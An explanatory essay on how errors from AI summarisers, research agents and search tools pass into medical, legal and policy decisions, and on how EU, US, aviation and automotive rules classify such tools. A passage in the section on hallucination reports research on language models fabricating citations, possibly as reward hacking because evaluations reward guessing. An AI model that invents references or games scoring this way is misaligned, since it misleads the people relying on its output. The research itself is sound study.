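# How errors from low-stakes AI tools reach high-stakes decisions

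## What an upstream tool is and how its errors travel

An upstream tool is an AI tool whose output people use to make a decision. Examples include programs that answer search queries, summarise documents, draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, sort incoming referrals or book appointments. A person or committee makes the downstream decision, such as a treatment, a ban or a funding rule. Because the tools don't make that decision, people usually assume they are harmless office software.

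The output of upstream tools still becomes evidence. A doctor with a few minutes to review a two-hundred-page file will read the summary, and if it leaves out an allergy, the doctor may prescribe as though there were none. One such error reached a police report, which relied on a football match that never took place.

### From source to decision

A chain is the sequence of sources, tools, documents and people that leads to a downstream decision. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that has most of these parts. A researcher writes a systematic review, a study that gathers the published research on a question, about the side effects of a medicine. The review reports a certain reaction in five articles out of 100, but a chatbot made up all five. Resnik and Hosseini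 think the researcher committed misconduct if they never checked the references. The sources in this case are the published articles, the tool is the chatbot, and the intermediate document is the review, where the invented references look exactly like the 95 real ones. The chain is complete if we add a reader, who sits on a committee that writes prescribing guidelines, and a decision, which is whether some patients should stop taking the medicine.

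The committee member never sees the chatbot, and the software in between does little to catch its errors. Researchers keep their references in programs such as EndNote, Zotero and Mendeley. Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* that none of the three automatically checks whether a stored work exists. Their review favours a newer rival product, but this observation doesn't depend on the rival's quality.

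A single tool can also contain a chain. "Deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, divide the work among several AI agents. One searches, another takes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each agent's sentences only against the material that agent had received, so they could separate the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, snippets that an agent copied from a single page had mistakes in 3.8% of cases, while summaries that combined all the pages from a search had mistakes in 62.0% of the sampled sentences. These mistakes could be lost or incomplete citations as well as invented content. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and roughly 31% of its errors were statements that its input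 didn't support. The automated judge behind these figures agreed exactly with human annotators on only 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so the figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, but the gap between copying and combining is too wide for the judge's errors to explain.

### Why a language model can invent a reference

A language model predicts which words come next in a text. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains, developers first pre-train the model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it towards helpful answers. Neither stage gives the model a catalogue in which to look things up. This makes references difficult, because a model easily learns their regular format of surname, initials, year, title and journal, but cannot use that format to work out arbitrary details such as the third author's name.

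In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different plausible title, along with a different university and year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

The same four researchers set out a statistical reason for this in a later paper: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, start from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every candidate text. One can therefore turn it into a classifier, which labels a text valid if its probability exceeds a threshold and false otherwise. Test that classifier on an even mix of true texts and random plausible falsehoods, and write err_iiv ("is it valid") for its misclassification rate. The rate at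 which the model generates falsehoods, err, then obeys

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible false ones. This ratio is small for a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and pre-training tends to make it small. When facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, the classifier does well and the lower bound on the model's error rate is low. Without a pattern, the classifier can rely only on what the training text contained. A rule of thumb from a simplified setting is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such errors would still occur if the training text contained no falsehoods.

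This argument explains errors about references less well than errors about birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023) noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there is no statistical reason for pre-training to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references, since a well-known article appears in many bibliographies. Models may still make errors on references partly because obscure articles don't appear in many bibliographies, and probably also because of what happens after pre-training.

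Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore can't lower a model's score, and developers who pick models by their scores end up favouring the ones that guess. If a wrong answer lost L points instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

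Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a similar argument about incentives. The experiment used 900 questions and twelve openly available models at different stages of training, and varied whether the prompt asked for citations. Asking for them sharply raised the fabrication rate in models that had been through the later stages. The effect was 47.8 percentage points higher in these models than in the three that had only been pre-trained, partly because those three fabricated less when asked. Longer answers did not fully explain the increase, because asking for citations had a larger effect than asking for an equally long answer, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the preregistered one. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the later training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Training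 models to follow instructions could explain the results as well as rewarding them for looking scholarly, because a model trained to do as asked will supply references on request. The later training therefore makes fabrication worse in these models, but nobody has yet shown which part of it is responsible. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) conjectures that models trained to use a search tool keep citing when the tool is switched off, and invent what they would have retrieved.

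Fabricated references are often partly real. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports references with the correct first author and made-up coauthors, and a real heart-disease title with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. It also reports that two models declined a substantial share of requests because they could not supply reliable details, so a model that lacks a reference does not always invent one.

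### Tools that look things up first

The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and the language model uses those passages to write an answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to switching from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. If a user asks for the year of an obscure court case, a model on its own may produce a realistic-looking year, whereas a retrieval system can find the year in the case record.

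Looking up documents before answering helps only if the tool finds the right passage and reports it accurately. Both steps can go wrong in legal research, where two passages can closely resemble each other even though only one is still good law. In the tests by Magesh and colleagues, a LexisNexis product answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A Westlaw product attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules a paragraph they do not contain. These products may have improved in the more than two years since, but their method still depends on both steps.

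Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, paired two retrievers with four language models and asked all eight systems questions about European data-protection law and a national civil code. Of GPT-5's answers on data protection, 20.1% contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim when a keyword-based retriever supplied the passages, and 36.2% did when the retriever matched by meaning. For a small Llama model on the civil code, the keyword-based retriever led to more such answers, 45.8% against 32.1%. Neither retriever was better in both cases, so a buyer cannot work out a system's error rate by testing its retriever and language model separately.

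More searching does not solve the problem either. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) let two research agents make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches, before writing. As the number of calls rose, the share of cited claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. The size of the drop is uncertain because the grading was done by a language model, calibrated against 50 to 100 human-reviewed judgments. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) similarly points out that a model connected to a bibliographic database can still corrupt the records while processing them.

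### The kinds of error

The errors that enter a chain differ in what a reader would have to do to notice them.

- A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Resnik and Hosseini give the example of a 1998 book by the philosopher Thomas Kuhn on the ethics of science and technology, which Kuhn never wrote. A search for the title exposes it.
- An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not contain what the writer cites it for. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an AI-written report dated the end of a British investigation into Amazon to February 2024 and cited the government's page on the case, where the closing date is 3 November. Somebody has to open the page.
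- An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the tool's output leaves out. Suppose a witness testifies to having seen the driver's face, concedes an hour later that it was dark, and the summary keeps only the first statement. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats omissions as something reviewers need help to find, and reasonably so, since a check of every sentence in the summary would turn up nothing wrong.
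- A distortion keeps the fact but changes its meaning. If a trial found a drug safe in patients under 60 and the summary calls it safe, the summary contains a false statement with a true one behind it.
- Retrieval bias is a systematic tendency of a search or ranking tool to surface some sources and miss others. When Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, ran cardiology searches, the articles from ChatGPT-5 had a median of 130 citations and those from the PubMed database 31. Much-cited articles may well be the better ones, but an early warning about a side effect is likely to sit in a paper that hardly anyone has cited yet.
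- Wrong routing or scheduling puts the right information in the wrong queue. Imagine a tool that files a referral for chest pain as routine, so that the cardiologist reads an entirely accurate letter six weeks late.

Fabricated references and unsupported citations need separate checks, and evaluators often run only one of them. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), existing tests of research agents check whether a source supports the claim, but not whether the cited URL exists. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) states that no current benchmark traces a claim through its citation to the passage in the source and also assesses the source's reliability.

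### Counting wrong decisions

How much harm an upstream tool does depends on more than how often it errs. A simple formula separates the factors:

wrong decisions per year = N × e × p × m

N is the number of times people use the tool in a year, and e is the share of its outputs that contain an error. p is the share of those errors that are pivotal, meaning they change the downstream decision if nobody catches them. The miss rate, m, is the share of errors that get past every check between the tool and the decision.

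A hypothetical hospital system uses two AI tools. One summarises patient files, and the other proposes diagnoses from scans, a use that most people regard as high-stakes.

| | Summariser | Diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year (N) | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Outputs with an error (e = 3% for both) | 6,000 | 60 |
| Pivotal errors (p = 5% and 50%) | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions (m = 40% for both) | 120 | 12 |
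| Wrong decisions per 10,000 uses | 6 | 60 |

Over the year, the summariser causes ten times as many wrong decisions as the diagnostic tool, even though a single use of it is only a tenth as likely to end in one. The two tools would cause the same number if only 0.5% of the summariser's errors were pivotal, or if doctors missed 4% of them instead of 40%. A developer can measure e in a laboratory, but p and m depend on what a particular hospital does with the summaries and who reads them.

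An "error rate" can count claims or whole outputs, and the two can differ greatly. In the best system that Das and colleagues tested on data-protection law, 1.5% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one such claim, because each answer made about 18 claims. If N counts summaries, e must be the share of summaries that contain an error. Strictly, m should be the miss rate for pivotal errors, which may draw more scrutiny than trivial ones or may go unnoticed because they look so plausible. The formula also gives every wrong decision the same weight, regardless of how much it harms the patient.

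More seriously, it treats errors as separate events. One invented article can enter a review, then a guideline that cites the review, then a textbook that cites both, and a doctor who consults all three will seem to have found three independent confirmations. Checking the documents against each other will not catch this shared-source error.

Disagreements about how to judge upstream tools are, in effect, disagreements about which parts of this calculation matter. Some people judge a tool only by its own task, so they would assess a summariser on the quality of its summaries and not on what others later do with them. Others judge it by the decision it feeds, so a summariser used in cancer treatment has to meet the standards of cancer treatment. A third group judges the whole chain, because the same tool can be safe in a clinic that checks its output and dangerous in one that does not.

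## The case for judging each tool by its own task

The case for judging a tool by its own task starts with who is responsible for what. If a cancer doctor reads an AI-written summary, the doctor still chooses the treatment, has the training and licence to do so, and answers for the result. The summariser's maker cannot know which patient the next file describes or how carefully the doctor will read. On this view it is fair to hold makers responsible for the quality of the summaries, which they control, and to keep the heaviest legal duties for software that itself diagnoses, scores or selects people. Lawmakers and regulators in the EU and the US have adopted versions of this view.

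### The European exemption

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, whose providers must test and document them and make human oversight possible. Annex III lists the uses that make a tool high-risk, in eight areas that include hiring, education, policing, migration and public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a listed tool is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This is the current wording, as given in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

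A provider, usually the company that makes the tool, can claim this exemption if it intends the tool for any of four kinds of task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of each.

- **A narrow procedural task.** One exempt tool sorts school applications by the grade applied for. Another scans visa files, turns them into searchable text, files the documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The visa tool would lose its exemption if it hid documents, labelled some as more useful than others or suggested a next step.
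- **Improving work that a person has already completed.** A program may flag contradictions in a finished report or link its conclusions to the evidence. It may not check a decision and put forward a substantially different one.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A program may look for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the teacher's original assessment unless a person properly reviews the case.
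- **A task that prepares for an assessment.** A program may give a benefits official the legal provisions and internal guidelines that bear on a case. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, also name indexing, searching and linking. A tool that evaluates the particular applicant or recommends an outcome does not qualify.

The Commission published this draft in May 2026. It is not binding. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of the year as the target for a final version.

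A provider that meets one of the conditions does not have to show separately that the risk is low. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain, so it wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the rule about material influence. A provider cannot make a tool exempt simply by requiring a person to approve its output. It also cannot exempt one component of a larger system whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals.

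The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that looks for departures from a company's hiring policy could meet the condition on past decisions, but it is still high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count as profiling.

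A program that summarises one applicant's file is harder to classify. It prepares for an assessment, as a search tool does. But the visa tool is not allowed to hide documents, and every summary leaves something out. The provider is the first to judge such questions, because the exemption rests on self-assessment.

Before selling the tool, an exempt provider must still write down what it is for, why it falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why it does no profiling. The provider must also register the tool in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, and can fine a provider that misclassified a tool to escape the rules. The Commission had proposed to drop registration, but Parliament and the Council restored it with simpler content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended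 the Act in July, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The classification rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027.

### Two American tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software that meets all four of a set of criteria, whereas a European provider needs to meet only one of the conditions in Article 6(3). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must not process medical images or signals such as a heart trace. According to CITI Program, a training provider, it must also work with medical information such as patient data and trusted clinical references, support a clinician's decision without driving it, and let the clinician understand why it makes a recommendation. A program that suggests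 a drug could therefore qualify if it shows the guideline behind the suggestion, but not if it gives no reasons. Software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device because no clinician reviews the output before it is used.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), first issued on 6 January. Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software*, dates a further version to 29 January. The main relaxation is that the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, as the National Law Review reports. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift.

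The US government applies a different test to its own use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health, safety or access to a job. A footnote adds that AI can be part of the process leading to such a decision without being a principal basis for it. Some uses, including medical diagnosis and the screening of job applicants, count as high-impact unless an official documents why they do not meet the definition. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review.

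The government's personnel office applied this test to hiring in August 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) allows a program to summarise a résumé against the job's requirements and point to the supporting documents. The program's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and justifies the decision from it. If officials merely ratify the output, it is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure. Kupor's memorandum gives the personnel office's interpretation of Vought's, which remains the controlling text.

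Each of these rules requires someone to judge how much the tool's output shapes the decision, as well as what task the tool performs. Each exemption therefore depends on the factual assumption that the output's influence is small. Four arguments support this lighter treatment.

### An accountable person decides

A doctor or official can check a summary against its source, and has a reason to do so because they are accountable for the decision. In the most careful version of this argument, Kupor says that when an official reviews the record, the review justifies the decision and the summary is only a convenience. An error in the summary then does no harm, because the official would have reached the same result without it. On this view, the miss rate m in the formula for wrong decisions is close to zero.

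A review thorough enough to make the summary harmless also uses much of the time the summary was supposed to save. Kupor expects the official to rely on the whole application package, of which the summary is one part. A doctor with a few minutes and a two-hundred-page file cannot do the same. Linking each sentence to its source makes the summary's contents quicker to check, but it does not help a reader find omissions, because omitted facts have no links.

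Researchers can measure how often people miss errors by planting some in summaries, giving the summaries to doctors or officials under normal time pressure, and counting how many get through. Who deserves the blame for a missed error is a moral and legal question that experiments cannot settle, and one can reasonably blame the doctor. But blaming the doctor afterwards does not protect the patient, so a regulator who wants to prevent harm still needs to know how often doctors miss errors.

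### Duties on harmless tools cost more than they save

The European Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. A company with twenty small office tools would pay between €477,000 and €808,000 if all of them fell into that class. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) describes the high-risk duties as disproportionate for small companies. ACT is an industry group that lobbies for such companies, but the EU's legislators also conceded in the July amendment that the burden had been "heavier than expected", which they blamed on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Delay can also do harm, and Kupor warns that agencies may be making federal hiring slower and worse by failing to adopt AI.

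The argument is convincing for a program that sorts school applications by grade. If the program causes one wrong decision a year, and a phone call corrects it, preventing that error is not worth €40,400.

The result is different for the hypothetical hospital summariser, with 200,000 uses and 120 wrong decisions a year. Even at the upper estimate, compliance would cost about 20 cents per use in the first year. If the extra testing and monitoring prevented a tenth of the wrong decisions, the hospital system would avoid 12 at about €3,400 each, which is cheap if even a few involve serious harm. This estimate excludes the hospital's own compliance costs, and the one-tenth reduction is an assumption. The argument needs evidence that a tool is harmless and that the duties would prevent little harm, and neither a low price nor an ordinary task is evidence of that.

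### People also search and summarise badly

Before hospitals had software to summarise files, junior doctors summarised them or nobody did. Junior doctors get tired and skip pages, and no law requires a conformity assessment of their summaries. It would be odd to demand near-perfection from a program while accepting a worse summary from a person. Vought's memorandum reflects this concern by requiring agencies to assess the expected benefit of high-impact AI against their existing processes.

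Suppose people leave a relevant error in 5% of summaries and the program does so in 3%. With the same share of pivotal errors and the same miss rate as before, the human summaries would lead to 200 wrong decisions a year and the program's to 120. A rule that kept the program out of the hospital for a year would cause 80 extra wrong decisions.

This is the easiest of the four arguments to test, because researchers can give people and programs the same files and compare their summaries, as they can compare human and machine errors in citing. They would have to compare more than error rates, however. A reader may trust a fluent machine summary more than a colleague's hurried note, and so miss a larger share of its errors. A fault in one widely used program can also recur in every hospital that buys it, whereas junior doctors make different mistakes from one another. Researchers should also compare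 the program with whatever it replaces. If the doctor used to read the file personally, a program that summarises better than a junior doctor can still lead to worse decisions.

### Inherited stakes have no stopping point

If a summariser counts as high-stakes because a doctor reads its output when choosing a cancer treatment, then so do the transcription program that supplied the text, the search engine that found it and the spelling checker that corrected it. Almost every general-purpose tool contributes to some grave decision, so almost every tool would be high-stakes, and the label would no longer help a regulator decide where to send its inspectors.

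American officials have already faced this problem. Vought's memorandum adopts the statutory definition of an AI system, which excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report on every use of off-the-shelf AI. Agencies need only certify that such uses exist, though they must still report each high-impact use individually.

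EU legislators faced a similar question about AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They worried that an unclear definition of "safety component" would make the high-risk class too broad, and stated that being part of a regulated product does not by itself give a tool a safety function. The amended Act therefore excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety. But the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

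The argument defeats a rule that calls a tool high-stakes if it has any connection to a grave decision. It is weaker against a rule that considers how much each step influences the next. Suppose one in ten of a spelling checker's errors changes the meaning of a summary, one in twenty of those would change the treatment if nobody caught it, and doctors miss 40% of these. Only two in every thousand of the checker's errors would then lead to a wrong treatment. When influence shrinks this quickly, tools far enough from the decision can be treated as low-stakes, although a tool with enough users can still cause many wrong decisions at a low rate.

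Defenders of the task-based view can reply that nobody can do this calculation. The maker of a spelling checker does not know who will use it or for what, and cannot wait to find out before selling it. With a list of exempt tasks, a company can check in advance whether its tool is exempt. This seems to me the best reason to exempt tools by task, but it holds only if the exempt tasks have little influence on decisions.

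Researchers could also test this by picking tools from the EU's register of exempt systems, giving officials the same cases with correct output, faulty output and no output, and counting how often the decision changes. If faulty output did change decisions, the findings could lead to a change in the rules, because the Act requires the Commission to delete any of the four conditions if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

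## The case for judging a tool by the decision it feeds

The opposing view is that a tool is as high-stakes as the decisions that rely on it. A kitchen scale that is two grams out is good enough for flour, but a pharmacist who used it to weigh a strong drug could kill someone. The scale does the same task in both cases. Similarly, a program that summarises documents needs little testing if a sales team uses the summaries to prepare for meetings, but a lot of testing if a cancer doctor uses them to find out which drugs a patient has already had. A patient who gets the wrong drug suffers the same harm whether the error began in the summary or in a program that recommends drugs.

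### How engineers rate their tools

Engineers who build cars and aircraft judged their tools this way long before anyone did so for AI. A compiler, which turns an engineer's code into instructions for a chip, never goes into the car, but a faulty one can put an error into the software that controls the brakes. So under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, car makers and their suppliers rate each software tool separately for each use.

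The engineers first rate tool impact (TI), which is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect an existing one. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the definitions. The rating is TI1 if the engineers can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. They then rate tool error detection (TD), which is their confidence that they would prevent the malfunction or catch the faulty output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2 and anything less TD3. Checks outside the tool, such as later tests of the finished software, count towards this confidence.

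Together the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool rated TI1 always gets TCL1. For a tool rated TI2, the TCL has the same number as the TD rating, so TI2 and TD3 give TCL3. A higher number means less confidence. According to Siemens, a TCL1 tool needs nothing further, but engineers must qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool by gathering evidence that it is fit for this use.

Engineers grade a car part from A to D by how dangerous its failure would be, and the kind of evidence needed for a tool depends on that grade. For a TCL3 tool used on a grade A part, a good record of past use may be enough. For a grade D part, the standard highly recommends either testing the tool or using one that its maker developed under a safety standard.

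According to OneSpin's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification*, most tools get an impact rating of TI2 because they can either introduce errors or miss them. The detection rating therefore mostly determines which tools need qualification. This also answers much of the worry that inherited stakes have no stopping point, since even a spelling checker could get TI2 but would need no qualification if later checks reliably caught its errors.

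In terms of the formula for wrong decisions, the impact rating depends on whether p, the share of errors that are pivotal, could be above zero. The detection rating is a rough estimate of m, the miss rate. Neither rating uses the error rate e, so a vendor can't improve a tool's confidence level by showing that the tool rarely fails. That evidence matters only later, when the engineers qualify the tool.

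Aviation has a similar system, but the danger of a failure affects the rating from the start. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires a developer to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The table below gives the tool qualification level (TQL). A companion standard from 2011, DO-330, sets out the work required at each level, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

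| Worst effect of a failure in the aircraft software | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result is a reason to skip another check | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same code-writing program is a TQL-1 tool if its code helps to fly the aircraft, and a TQL-4 tool if a failure in that code would be a minor nuisance to the crew.

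The middle column also fits a common situation in research. Suppose a journal buys a program that checks whether every cited article exists, and the editor then stops asking reviewers whether the articles support the claims. Even if the program works perfectly, unsupported citations will get through more easily than before, because the editor now treats a pass as evidence that the articles support the claims, which the program never checked.

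### Rating a literature-search tool

A committee that writes prescribing guidelines might use an AI tool to find studies of a medicine's side effects. To rate the tool as a car maker would, the committee would list the ways the tool could fail and estimate how likely its own procedures were to catch each failure. The ratings might be as follows.

| Use | Failure | Existing check | TI | TD | TCL |
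|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding articles for a staff newsletter | Any | None | TI1 | TD3 | TCL1 |
| Finding studies for the guideline | Invents a reference | A librarian looks up every reference | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Finding studies for the guideline | Misdescribes a real study | Members read most of the studies in full | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Finding studies for the guideline | Misses a relevant study | None | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

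For the guideline, the tool's overall level is TCL3, because its worst failure determines the level. Buying a tool that never invents references would not improve the level, since the librarian already catches invented references. A second search by the librarian might improve it by finding some of the missing studies.

A second search helps more when it differs from the first. Suppose the AI tool misses 10 relevant studies. If the librarian has an 80% chance of finding each one, about 2 stay missing. But if both searches use the same database and 6 of the 10 studies are not in it, at least 6 stay missing, however careful the librarian is.

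The car makers' method does not transfer perfectly. ISO 26262 puts no numbers on "high" or "medium" confidence, and a committee has less to base its judgment on than a car maker. Engineers can test the finished brakes, but a committee that missed a study may never find out. Engineers also record which version of a tool they assessed. The vendor of a search tool may replace the language model behind it without telling anyone, and the committee's evidence about the old model would then be of little use for judging the new one.

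### The credit score that counted as a decision

European law contains a version of the same idea. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether a company that only supplies information can be making a decision. The company, a German credit agency called SCHUFA, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

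A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued, as makers of upstream tools usually do, that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

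Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court found that the score met all three conditions.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. For the last condition, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. Since the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

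The CJEU rejected the alternative of treating the score as a preparatory act and only the bank's refusal as a decision, because companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The applicant would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Under the ruling, an agency may produce such scores only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

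The ruling has limited reach. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so a score that lenders treated as one factor among many might not be covered. Article 22 also protects individuals from automated evaluation of their personal data. A tool that searches for studies of a medicine does not evaluate anyone's personal data, even if the resulting guideline affects millions of patients.

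The same facts would be harder to establish for a summary. We can count how many applicants with low scores a bank refuses, but a summary has no score to compare with the treatment, and hospitals don't record what a doctor would have done after reading the whole file. Still, the court's reasoning undermines the idea that a maker can settle the matter by pointing out that somebody else makes the final decision.

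### Systems made of several tools

The European Commission takes a similar approach in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which also give examples of exempt tasks. When the combined output of several components materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission classifies them all as one system, and each component loses its exemption. The rule also covers teams of AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Without it, a provider could split a high-risk system into parts that each looked harmless.

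A component can stay outside the high-risk class if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. In a hiring system, for example, one component might transcribe interviews, another summarise the transcripts, a third rank the candidates and a fourth book the meeting rooms. On a plain reading of the draft, the first three form one high-risk system because the ranking depends on the transcripts and summaries, but the room-booking component could stay out.

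The Commission decides whether a task is preparatory, and so possibly exempt, by looking at its role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. It also repeats the Act's explanation that material influence means an impact on the substance of a decision and thereby on its outcome. By that definition, a summary that an official reads in place of an applicant's file would be hard to exempt, because an omission could change the outcome.

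Human involvement does not change whether a use is on the high-risk list, because the class depends on what the system is for. Human oversight is also one of the duties on high-risk systems, so if oversight alone took a system out of the class, a provider could avoid the other duties by meeting this one. What people do can still help a provider show that a tool's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the tool only improves finished work.

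Under ISO 26262, a reliable check on a tool's output can lower the tool's classification to TCL1, which requires no tool qualification. A car maker that claims TD1, meaning high confidence that the tool's errors will be prevented or detected, runs the later tests itself and has to justify its confidence in them. A company that sells hiring software doesn't control how carefully its customers' managers read the output, so its promise that a person will review it is much weaker evidence.

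The final guidelines had not appeared by early December. The Commission had extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a vendor of compliance software. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that providers of listed systems have until December 2027 to comply, but that only one of the technical standards meant to help them has come out so far.

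The Act's list of high-risk uses also limits how far this reasoning applies. The list includes tools that help judges research facts and law, so the same legal search tool can be high-risk when a judge uses it and unregulated when a student does, which fits the decision-based view. But it doesn't include tools that help a committee write prescribing guidelines, even when several are used together.

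### When a summary becomes a medical device

British health bodies have changed their position on tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes. In June 2025, NHS England told doctors that any of these tools that summarises consultations must be registered as at least a Class 1 medical device, the lowest class. SSLMCs, a group of local committees representing family doctors, summarised the notice for its members.

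The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does not judge a tool by the decision it feeds in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. Under this guidance, a tool is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely to summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. Nor is a tool that drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record, or one that suggests billing and diagnosis codes for conditions that somebody explicitly named. A tool is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it orders tests by itself. The MHRA reasons that use in a medical setting does not give a product a medical purpose, even if its output is valuable for clinical decisions.

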